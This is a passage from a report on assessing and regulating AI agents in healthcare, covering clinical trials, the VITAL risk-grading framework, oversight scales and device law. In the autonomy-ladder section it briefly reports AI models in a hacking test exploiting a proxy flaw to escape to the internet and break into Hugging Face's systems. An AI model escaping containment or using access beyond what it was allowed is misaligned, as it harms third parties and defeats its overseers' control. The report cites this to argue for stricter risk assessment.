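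After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw result pointed the other way, probably because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group. If treatment failed more often at such clinics regardless of the tool, the raw comparison made the tool look worse than it was. Neither result established that patients benefited.

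The officers' recorded decisions did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the figure for treatment plans was similar. The median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool. The language model cost about four US cents per patient.

Better decisions didn't lead to clearly better health, partly because officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, but officers followed it fully in only 195 and ignored it in 232. Another reason is that treatment seldom failed with or without the tool, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

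Two weeks is also a short time to follow patients. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A child sent home with such a defect might seem well for weeks, and a 14-day count would then record no failure. The trial used GPT-4o, now an old model. A newer one would probably give better advice, but the officers would still have to act on it.

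### Advising clinicians: breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of stronger evidence. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read either by two radiologists, as is normal in Sweden, or with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read those at highest risk.

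Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include tumours that the screening missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a rate more than about 18% higher with AI.

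MASAI found that accuracy improved and specialists had less work, and checked both findings against what later happened to the women. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Screening suits this kind of trial unusually well because it concerns one disease and one decision, and missed cases are eventually discovered. Penda's officers treated everything from fevers to skin complaints, so no single outcome could measure the value of better advice.

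### Talking to patients: AMIE

AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. Google had previously tested it on actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and their doctor received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it if the patient seemed in danger or very distressed, if the advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked.

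Of the 114 patients who began a chat with Google's medical-history chatbot, 100 finished it and 98 also saw their doctor. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 visits. In another 16 surveys, doctors said they had not had a chance to read it.

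A hundred chats without a stop is a good start, but even if 3% of chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in a hundred. The practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 3% of those would be about 44 dangerous or distressing chats. The patients were also easier than average to serve safely, because the study excluded people who needed emergency care, had a mental health complaint, were pregnant, did not speak English as their main language, or could only use a phone.

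AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Reviewers who didn't know which work was AMIE's rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors' and found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

This comparison probably favors AMIE slightly. Many of the doctors had read its suggestions before making their own diagnosis, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE may therefore have influenced the diagnosis the researchers scored it against. On the other hand, only the doctors could examine patients.

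The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes further than the evidence, because the study had no comparison group. The study also did not test whether AMIE saves time or improves access. Every patient already had an appointment, and every chat took up a physician's time. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announces a trial with the US provider Included Health that will compare Google's AI with standard practice. That trial should provide much more evidence on whether patients benefit.

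Google has also tested an agent that only helps people prepare for an appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either one of two versions of the agent or an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions. People who used the agent were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used the chatbot. Clinicians rated the agent's conversations as more comprehensive and about as safe. Participants answered a survey right after the chat, so the study doesn't show whether their appointments went better.

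A model's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how well patients will do with it. In a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), members of the British public worked through written medical scenarios. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Some users left out important details, and others missed the right answer in the chatbot's reply. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji cites the study in advising patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. The chatbots in the study were from 2024, and current ones are probably better at asking for missing details, but a hospital should still test a patient-facing tool with patients, including some who describe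 their symptoms badly.

### Acting: bills, messages and orders

The agents that suppliers launched in 2026 cover much of a hospital's paperwork. Epic's Art drafts notes and other clinical documents, Penny helps hospitals collect bills and avoid denials (insurers' refusals to pay), and Emmie answers patients' questions and helps them make appointments. Ross reports Epic's own claims that Art produces discharge summaries 20% to 30% faster and that Penny has reduced coding-related denials by 20%. Ross gives no figure for Emmie.

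These figures measure speed and income, not how often discharge summaries omit a medicine or whether bills are correct. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 claims a month and insurers refuse 300 of them because of coding. A 20% reduction would mean 60 fewer refusals. The agent could achieve this by correcting mistakes or by choosing codes that insurers rarely question, and an overcharge that an insurer paid would count as a success. To tell whether the coding was correct, billing staff would have to check a random sample of paid claims as well as the refused ones.

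Hospitals' own figures have similar gaps. The hours of chart review that ECU Health says it saves don't show whether patient transfers became faster or safer. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Ross that the new agents are hard to judge because the public gets so little information about how companies developed and tested them.

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages show why a hospital should time the whole task. In a 2024 study at UC San Diego Health, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that clinicians given AI drafts spent about 22% more time reading messages, wrote replies that were about 18% longer, and took no less time to reply. Today's drafts are surely better, but clinicians still have to read them. An agent that answers patients directly would save clinicians that time, but nobody would correct its mistakes before the patient read them.

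Some agents now handle prescriptions. Amazon's health assistant can manage renewals, and in March 2026 the company began offering it to people who aren't patients of its clinics. The Utah pilot goes further by letting the AI itself renew some prescriptions. Such uses could improve access more than an AI scribe can, but they have the least trial evidence.

### Should AI treat patients who have no clinician?

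The evidence for access is weak across all these uses:

| Use | Accuracy | Clinicians' time | Access to care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Occasional significant errors in drafts | 16 minutes less documentation per eight scheduled hours | About half an extra visit a week |
| AI Consult | Better recorded decisions; no proven gain in health | No saving | Not tested: every patient saw a clinical officer |
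| AI-supported breast screening | More cancers found | 44% fewer readings | Not tested |
| AMIE | Diagnoses rated about as good as doctors' | A physician watched every chat | Not tested: every patient had an appointment |
| Billing agent | Fewer denials, by the maker's figures; correctness unknown | Not reported | Not an aim |

Advocates of autonomous care argue that AI could do the most good by improving access. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology in the United States, held a workshop on the subject in November 2025, where participants discussed two uses: mental health chatbots and the treatment of high blood pressure. About 120 million US adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four has it under control, although effective drugs are generally cheap. Good treatment requires frequent readings and small dose changes, and few practices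 have the staff to provide this for everyone. An AI system could check readings every day and adjust the dose according to approved rules.

The workshop's participants felt strongly that hospitals should compare such a system with the care patients get now, which may be none. For example, a rural county might have 1,000 people with high blood pressure, 250 of whom have it under control. A well-staffed clinic could raise that number to 600, and an autonomous system could raise it to 400. The clinic would do better, but if the county can't hire anyone to run it, the system would still help 150 more people than current care does. The county would have to weigh that benefit against the harm to any patients who fainted or fell because their dose was too high.

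Many health leaders reject unsupervised use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports a November 2025 survey in which 62.5% of respondents said misinterpretation of data was the top risk of AI without human oversight, and 75% said they relied on people to validate its output. Carta Healthcare, a technology vendor, released the survey, and every percentage in the article is a multiple of 12.5, which suggests very few people took part. The leaders' concern is still reasonable, because Brodeur and colleagues had physicians watching every chat and Agweyu and colleagues had clinical officers who could ignore bad advice, so neither study shows what would happen without them. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also describe a "double bind" in US malpractice law, under which physicians can be held responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring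 good advice.

AI Consult's red alerts give each side some support. Experts judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of 1,000 cases, and without an officer that advice would have gone straight to the patient. But they judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 284 cases. A comparison that assumes a person in charge guarantees good care is therefore unfair to the AI.

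The workshop's argument about comparisons seems right, but trials are still needed. PHTI reports that randomised trials of blood-pressure tools have mostly tested systems in which a clinician makes or approves each change, and that these lowered blood pressure modestly. Systems that change doses by themselves have not yet been shown to do the same. The best places to test them are those where patients have no alternative and a remote clinician can step in when readings become dangerous. The US government is already funding related work. Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, reports that the government's ADVOCATE programme chose teams in June to build an autonomous agent for heart patients.

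### Choosing a first use

Most hospitals will start with something less ambitious. A manager can choose a first use in four steps:

1. Pick a frequent task. If a tool makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, a clinic that uses it 500 times a week has about five chances a week to notice one. A clinic that uses it ten times a week will wait about ten weeks for the first.
2. Measure how the task goes now, for at least a month, including the time it takes and the mistakes people make. It helps to give staff the tool in random order, as the Wisconsin trial did, because those still waiting show what would have happened without it.
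3. Check that someone will see the mistakes and can undo them. A clinician who was in the room can correct a wrong note before signing it, as long as familiarity with good drafts doesn't lead to careless reading. A patient may take a wrongly renewed medicine before anyone looks.
4. Name one person who answers for the results. That person needs time to check a sample of the tool's work and the authority to switch it off.

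Drafting visit notes passes these tests fairly easily, but it is a poor choice for a clinic whose main problem is a three-month waiting list. That clinic might do better with an agent that offers cancelled appointments to people on the list. Cancellations happen every day, and the clinic can count how many slots go unused. If the agent double-books a slot, staff will notice by the day of the appointment at the latest, and a receptionist can fix it. If the agent filled ten more slots a week, it would add about as many visits as giving scribes to 20 clinicians.

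## Defining a use and grading its risk

Once an organisation has chosen a use for an agent, it has to write the context-of-use statement. Testers need the statement to know what to test, and the organisation needs it to grade the risk. The risk grade determines how much testing and monitoring is enough.

### Writing a context-of-use statement

Burugupalli and colleagues, who developed the VITAL framework, want the statement to cover users, workflow, goal, permitted data, connected systems, decisions influenced, forbidden actions, escalation points and assumptions about human review. Suppose a clinic wants an agent to renew blood-pressure prescriptions, and its first draft reads: "The agent helps patients renew their regular medicines and refers complex cases to a clinician." Here is that draft, taken apart, beside a version the clinic could use:

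| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | "Patients" | Patients ask through the clinic's app; pharmacists handle the cases the agent passes on |
| Patients | Anyone with "regular medicines" | Adults aged 18 to 75 who have taken lisinopril or amlodipine at the same dose for six months; nobody who is pregnant or on dialysis |
| Permitted data | Not stated | Medication and allergy lists, a year of blood-pressure, kidney and potassium results, and the patient's answers in the app |
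| Decision influenced | "Helps" with renewals | Whether to send the pharmacy a 90-day renewal of the same drug and dose, with no clinician approving it first |
| Forbidden actions | Not stated | Starting or stopping a drug, changing a dose, renewing any other drug, dismissing an interaction warning |
| Escalation | "Complex cases" | A missing test, potassium above 5.5 mmol/L, a new symptom or possible pregnancy goes to a pharmacist the same working day |
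| Human review | "A clinician", at some point | A pharmacist reads 50 of the renewals already sent each week |

Suppose a 34-year-old woman asks for more lisinopril and mentions in the app that she is pregnant. Lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus. Her request counts as a renewal of a regular medicine under the vague version, which doesn't mark pregnancy as complex. Under the usable version, the agent must pass her request to a pharmacist. The list of permitted data also shows that the agent can't read clinic notes. It would miss a pregnancy recorded only there, so the app has to ask about pregnancy every time.

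When a statement of intended purpose doesn't name its patients, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) assumes the widest possible group. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) gives the example of an imaginary company that describes its eye software as "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes", although it trained the software only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The corrected statement limits the software to patients in that group with the earliest stage of the eye disease, and to use by trained optometrists with named scanners. It also commits the company to at least 97% sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software classifies correctly) and 88% specificity (the same share for people without it).

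The MHRA suggests checking whether someone could gather evidence that the claims in any such statement are true. A clinic can easily measure whether the agent escalates every patient with potassium above 5.5, but it can't measure whether the agent "refers complex cases", because nobody has defined a complex case.

A written limit doesn't stop a language model from going beyond it. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants at the regulator's February 2026 workshop thought disclaimers gave too little protection and wanted companies to build in technical barriers. It adds that giving a product more autonomy may count as changing its purpose, which can also change its legal risk class. If the clinic later lets the agent adjust doses, that use needs a new statement and a new grade, even if the supplier calls the change an update.

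### Where VITAL comes from

VITAL, published in November 2026, is the most detailed published method for turning such a statement into a risk grade for an agent. To develop it, Burugupalli and colleagues reviewed 113 sources, compared existing regulations and standards, and interviewed 18 experts from drug development, clinical research and AI computing. They found that existing rules cover intended use, data quality and control of changes fairly well, but give little detail on how to limit an agent's autonomy or reconstruct its steps. The experts described risk as a gradient that depends on autonomy, reversibility, transparency and the consequences for patients, and these became the four terms of VITAL's formula.

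The autonomy ladder is based largely on judgement, because the evidence is thinnest where the formula depends on it most. Of the 113 sources, only five dealt with the limits of autonomy and the points where people approve an agent's work, while 98 dealt with drift and continuous learning.

The framework has four layers:

1. **Frame.** Write the context of use and grade the risk.
2. **Establish.** Put eight kinds of control in place before testing, such as permissions limited to what the task needs, a register of approved data sources, and logs.
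3. **Validate.** Test how the agent plans, uses tools, retrieves information, hands work between components and works with people, by examining its trajectories as well as its answers.
4. **Document.** Keep ten kinds of evidence, from the test protocol to the monitoring plan, in as much detail as the risk grade calls for.

### The autonomy ladder

Grading starts with a base score, A, from a ten-step ladder. An assessor can give a half-step score to a use that falls between two steps.

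| Step | What the agent does | Example from drug development |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Retrieves information | Finds a passage in a trial protocol |
| A2 | Summarises it | Extracts the schedule of patient visits |
| A3 | Points out patterns | Shows that a trial involves many procedures |
| A4 | Applies fixed rules | Scores the burden on patients with a set formula |
| A5 | Recommends | Ranks possible outcome measures |
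| A6 | Recommends in light of changing circumstances | Ranks hospitals by location, staffing and competing trials |
| A7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to hospitals |
| A8 | Plans and takes steps towards a goal | Works through a trial's open monitoring findings |
| A9 | Balances competing goals | Weighs speed of enrolment against quality |
| A10 | Changes its own decision rules | Updates its scoring as it learns |

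The assessor has to score the agent's effective autonomy, which is what it could do if a safeguard failed or someone broke into it. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally. The models used a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server to reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Renewing prescriptions is very different from a hacking test, but the clinic's agent could misuse a permission through an ordinary mistake, without trying to escape.

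VITAL's term "effective autonomy" can confuse readers who check its source, because VITAL's meaning is closer to what the source calls "agency". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which Burugupalli and colleagues cite, uses "agency" for what a system can do and "autonomy" for how far it acts without people. Under those definitions, removing an approval step raises effective autonomy even if the system's permissions stay the same.

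VITAL also requires the assessor to grade the risk before taking human review into account. Reviewers can be overloaded, trust the machine too readily, or see only a final answer that hides an earlier mistake. If having a reviewer lowered the initial grade, the organisation would test the system less and would probably never find out whether the reviewer catches mistakes. VITAL instead requires the organisation to test the review like any other safeguard, then judge how much risk remains.

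### From base score to risk band

Three multipliers adjust the base score:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

| Multiplier | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to undo | Partly | Difficult | – |
| Transparency | Clear how it reached its output | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or contest | – |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects eligibility for a trial | Direct care or safety-critical action |

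A score below 5 is Low, from 5 to below 10 Moderate, from 10 to below 20 High, from 20 to below 35 Very High, and above 35 Critical. The published bands leave out a score of exactly 35. No combination of the published values produces that score, but an organisation that sets its own values should assign it to a band.

Three floor rules then override scores that are too low:

- A use that affects patients' eligibility is at least High.
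- A use in direct care is at least Very High.
- A use in direct care with a base score of 7 or more is Critical.

Without the floors, a tool that only looks up doses for a nurse would score 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, which is Low, even though a wrong dose could kill someone. Outside direct care, the highest score is 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75, so only direct-care uses can reach Critical.

### VITAL's four examples

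One of the four uses that Burugupalli and colleagues score is their epidemiology agent, which is based on a real AstraZeneca system. It gets A8 because it splits up a research question and carries out a plan. People can reject and rerun its analysis, so reversibility is 1. The notebook and logs let anyone reconstruct its work, so transparency is 1. Its reports might influence which drugs the company develops, which would affect patients indirectly, so the factor for patient impact is 1.25. The score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, just high enough to be rated High.

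The other three are an agent that ranks hospitals as trial sites, also based on a real AstraZeneca system, and two hypothetical agents. One of these forecasts enrolment and suggests how to rescue a trial that is falling behind, and the other compares trial designs. The last column gives the result when the developers repeated the scoring with multipliers closer to 1:

| Use | Calculation | Score and band | With smaller multipliers |
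|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 | 10.0, High | 8.8, Moderate |
| Choosing trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 | 6.9, Moderate | 6.1, Moderate |
| Enrolment rescue | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 | 11.7, High | 8.0, Moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 30.4, Very High | 17.6, High |

The trial-design agent scores highest because it weighs goals such as cost against the burden on patients, and because a design becomes harder to change as work on the protocol advances. The site-ranking agent scores lowest because it only makes recommendations and, in its developers' view, has no plausible impact on patients. That view seems too lenient, since the choice of hospitals affects which patients can join a trial. Changing the patient-impact multiplier to 1.25 gives a score of 8.6, which is still Moderate.

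These scores also reflect human review, despite the rule against counting it. The epidemiology agent has a low reversibility multiplier partly because people can reject its output before anyone uses it. Safin and Balta argue that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approves it. This stricter reading would not change the epidemiology agent's band, but it could change others.

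### Scoring the renewal agent

VITAL's examples don't include the clinic's renewal agent, so this scoring is only an illustration. The agent carries out a pre-approved action, which is A7. The clinic can cancel a renewal before the patient collects it but can't undo a dose the patient has swallowed, so reversibility is 1.25. Every renewal leaves a record of the data and rules behind it, so transparency is 1. Renewals are direct care, so patient impact is 3. The score is 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 3 = 26.25, which is rated Very High, but the floor rule makes the rating Critical.

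Suppose the clinic decides that the agent will only draft renewals and a pharmacist will sign each one. The agent now looks like A5, and a draft is easy to discard, so the score is 5 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 15. That score is in the High band, but the floor rule raises the grade to Very High. If the agent's login still allows it to send prescriptions, however, its effective autonomy is A7 and the grade remains Critical. Removing that permission takes almost no effort and lowers the grade from Critical to Very High, but the grade doesn't change if the clinic only tells the agent not to send prescriptions.

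Burugupalli and colleagues make this point less clear by including restricted permissions among the safeguards to count only after grading. A sensible reading is that withholding a permission from the agent lowers the base score, while a filter that blocks a permission the agent has should be counted only after grading.

Burugupalli and colleagues built VITAL for drug development, and they accept that another field would need its own definition of consequences and its own thresholds. If a hospital used VITAL unchanged, most clinical tools would fall into the top two bands. An AI scribe, for example, is roughly A2, but if the hospital treats notes as direct care, VITAL's floor for such uses makes it Very High, one band below an agent that renews prescriptions on its own.

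A hospital could start by replacing the single value of 3.0 with several values based on how badly and how directly an error could hurt someone. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* offers four tiers that might help: administrative errors, errors that misinform patients, errors that could mislead a clinician about diagnosis or treatment, and errors that could cause immediate harm.

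### How far to trust the number

Burugupalli and colleagues chose the multipliers to spread the examples across the bands, not from data on how often agents fail, and call them illustrative. With the smaller multipliers, three of the four uses dropped a band, and the epidemiology agent moved above enrolment rescue. With slightly larger ones, no use changed band. The trial-design agent ranked highest and site ranking lowest every time, so the method seems better at identifying the highest-risk and lowest-risk uses than at ordering those in between.

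A deeper problem is that the steps on the ladder are only ranks. A8 is higher than A4, but multiplying treats it as twice as risky, which nobody has shown. Hospitals have had the same problem with failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists what could go wrong and multiplies scores out of ten for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both equal 192, although the first describes a frequent minor problem and the second a rare serious one. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the minor problem's total but only 24 to the serious one's.

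VITAL produces similar ties. An agent that applies fixed rules in direct care scores 12 (4 × 3), and so does a goal-directed agent whose actions are hard to reverse but affect no patient (8 × 1.5). The floor rules separate them by raising the direct-care agent to Very High. In direct care, the floor rules usually determine the band, and the arithmetic changes it only for some advisory agents around A6 whose outputs are hard to undo and hard to explain.

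Shebl and colleagues also found that two hospital teams analysing the use of two antibiotics failed to list omitted doses, the most common problem in the hospitals' incident reports. A clinic defining an agent's use should therefore read its incident reports before deciding what the agent must escalate.

A look-up table avoids multiplying the scores. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) tested one from the car industry that gives most weight to severity. Nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored 63 possible failures in radiotherapy. The table flagged seven for action. The older method, which ranks the multiplied scores and adds every failure above a set severity, flagged the same seven and 23 more, and took over twice as long.

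Rangel and colleagues suggest that the table is less affected by differences in scoring, but their results don't really support this. Depending on how they combined the nine physicists' scores, the table selected 7, 8 or 38 failures, while the older method selected between 24 and 30. A table is quicker and easier to explain, but it still depends on people's scores.

Burugupalli and colleagues respond to such doubts by calling the formula a decision aid. They acknowledge that its terms may interact, since poor transparency probably matters more when an action is hard to reverse, and they encourage each organisation to set its own multipliers and thresholds. That is reasonable, but it also lets a company that wants to move quickly adjust the values until its preferred project falls into a lower risk band. An organisation should fix its values before it scores anything, and have someone outside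 the project approve any change.

### A simpler scale based on oversight

The scale from PHTI has no arithmetic. It grades a system by how closely a clinician oversees it, here with blood-pressure treatment as the example:

- **Level 1:** a device displays readings, and the clinician decides what to do.
- **Level 2:** the AI recommends a change of dose, and a clinician must approve it.
- **Level 3:** the AI tells patients to change their dose under approved rules, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety threshold.
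- **Level 4:** the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician overseeing it. PHTI called this level hypothetical in February 2026.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly defines five roles for the user, from an operator who gives every command to an observer who only watches.

A manager can quickly place the renewal agent on PHTI's scale. It acts alone and passes exceptions to a pharmacist, so it is Level 3. Staff can also see from the level what their job will be. But PHTI's scale gives credit for human review where VITAL does not. The drafting version is Level 2 even if its login can send prescriptions or the pharmacist signs a hundred drafts in five minutes. The scale also leaves out severity, so an agent that recommends a skin cream and one that recommends a chemotherapy dose are both Level 2. Participants in PHTI's workshop treated clinical risk as a separate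 question and wanted evidence standards to rise with it. A clinic could use PHTI's levels to plan the work, and VITAL's floor rules and effective autonomy to decide how much evidence it needs.

### When assessors disagree

Nobody has tested whether different people would give a use the same VITAL grade. Results from similar scales suggest that they will often differ by one step. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their ratings matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other for 96.7%. Rangel and colleagues found that their physicists still disagreed after discussion, most of all about how easily staff would detect a failure.

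In VITAL, moving a use one step on the ladder can change its risk grade. If an assessor put each of the four examples one step lower, the epidemiology agent would score 8.75 and enrolment rescue 9.8, and both would fall from High to Moderate. Burugupalli and colleagues plan a 12- to 18-month study with three to five agents at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and possibly other organisations. They may measure how often independent assessors agree and how many known faults the tests catch.

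Until then, two people should grade each use separately and compare their reasons. If they can't agree, the organisation should use the higher grade. The two security assessors differed most where documents described a safeguard but gave no proof that it was switched on. A clinic can settle such a disagreement about its renewal agent by logging in to a test copy of the record system as the agent and trying to send a prescription.

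## Finding out which rules apply

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom treats healthcare agents as a separate category. The rules depend on what an agent is for, whose data it uses and whether it acts on patients, so a good context-of-use statement contains much of the information needed to identify them. An adopter can work through six questions, noting whether each answer comes from binding law, guidance or a proposal. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, and an organisation may comply in another way if it can justify doing so. Proposals have no legal force, but they often show what a regulator will ask for later.

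### Does the system diagnose or treat?

In all three places, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor, prevent or treat disease. An agent that changes the dose of a heart drug is a device, but one that books appointments isn't, even if both run on the same language model.

In the United States, the definition is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II and Class III (high risk), and makers of riskier devices generally need its permission before selling them. The maker of a clinical agent would have little precedent to follow. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

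The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess the product before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

The EU AI Act adds a second set of binding duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need an outside assessment. Some Class I devices, which makers certify themselves, may be exempt, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, build in logs and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. Hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six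 months. If a hospital changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the hospital also takes on the maker's duties.

The high-risk duties have not started yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that triages emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems already on the market by the start date can stay outside the new duties until their design changes significantly, so an agent could become subject to them when its maker replaces the underlying model.

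In Great Britain, the binding law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. MHRA's *Understanding UK MDR 2002 regulations for medical devices* confirms that they apply to digital technology, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Many makers of AI software declare their own products to be Class I, with no outside check. *MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument* (Hill, 2026) describes draft regulations, published by the MHRA in May 2026, that would strengthen the requirements for software.

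### Does it only support a clinician?

US law leaves some clinical decision support outside the definition of a device. Congress created this exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and software has to meet all four of its conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
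3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The four conditions are binding, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not. The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the 2022 version went further than the law required, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The main change concerns software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. The FDA will now ease enforcement of the device rules for some of these products, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This helps suppliers, but such a product may still legally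 be a device, and the FDA could change its policy.

The agent that drafts kidney-test orders for patients on metformin probably meets all four conditions, because the pharmacist can see when each patient last had a test. The prescription-renewal agent fails the third condition because it sends renewals to the pharmacy without a professional deciding on them. Tools for patients and caregivers don't qualify either. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to any of these tools that meet the definition of a device.

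An agent that reads hundreds of pages of records before making a recommendation is harder to classify. A clinician may be able to open every source it cites but have no time to check whether it overlooked others. The guidance offers little help. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The fourth condition also concerns what the maker intends, so a hospital has to find out for itself whether its clinicians review the advice.

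The EU and the UK have no matching exclusion. Software that uses a patient's data to recommend a treatment is normally a device there, even if a doctor makes the final decision. A supplier's statement that its product "is not a medical device" may therefore be true in the US but false in the EU or the UK. Simpler writing tools can fall outside device law. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that MHRA guidance on AI scribes excludes products that only transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

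### Does it produce evidence for a drug application?

Drug regulators are more concerned with whether they can trust the evidence an AI system helped produce than with what the system is. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on judging whether an AI model is credible enough for its role in an application. The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, or tools that only make a company's operations more efficient and don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

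On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs. They cover laboratory work, trials, manufacturing and safety monitoring after approval. The principles are short, and EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) gives each one only a sentence or two. The right-hand column below applies them to an agent like AstraZeneca's epidemiology agent, on the assumption that a company wants to put its estimate of how common a disease is in an application:

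| Principle | What it could mean for the epidemiology agent |
|---|---|
| Human-centric by design | Check whether the analysis leaves out or misrepresents any group of patients |
| Risk-based approach | Test more thoroughly if the estimate supports a major claim than if it is background |
| Adherence to standards | Follow existing rules on research records, privacy and security |
| Clear context of use | State which question the agent answers and how the company will use the answer |
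| Multidisciplinary expertise | Involve an epidemiologist and a clinician as well as engineers |
| Data governance and documentation | Record the source of the data and each processing step, so that an inspector can retrace them |
| Model design and development | Use suitable data and a design whose workings people can examine |
| Risk-based performance assessment | Test the whole system, including how people use and approve its work |
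| Life cycle management | Retest on a schedule, and watch for changes in the data |
| Clear, essential information | Tell users in plain language what the agent can't do and what has changed |

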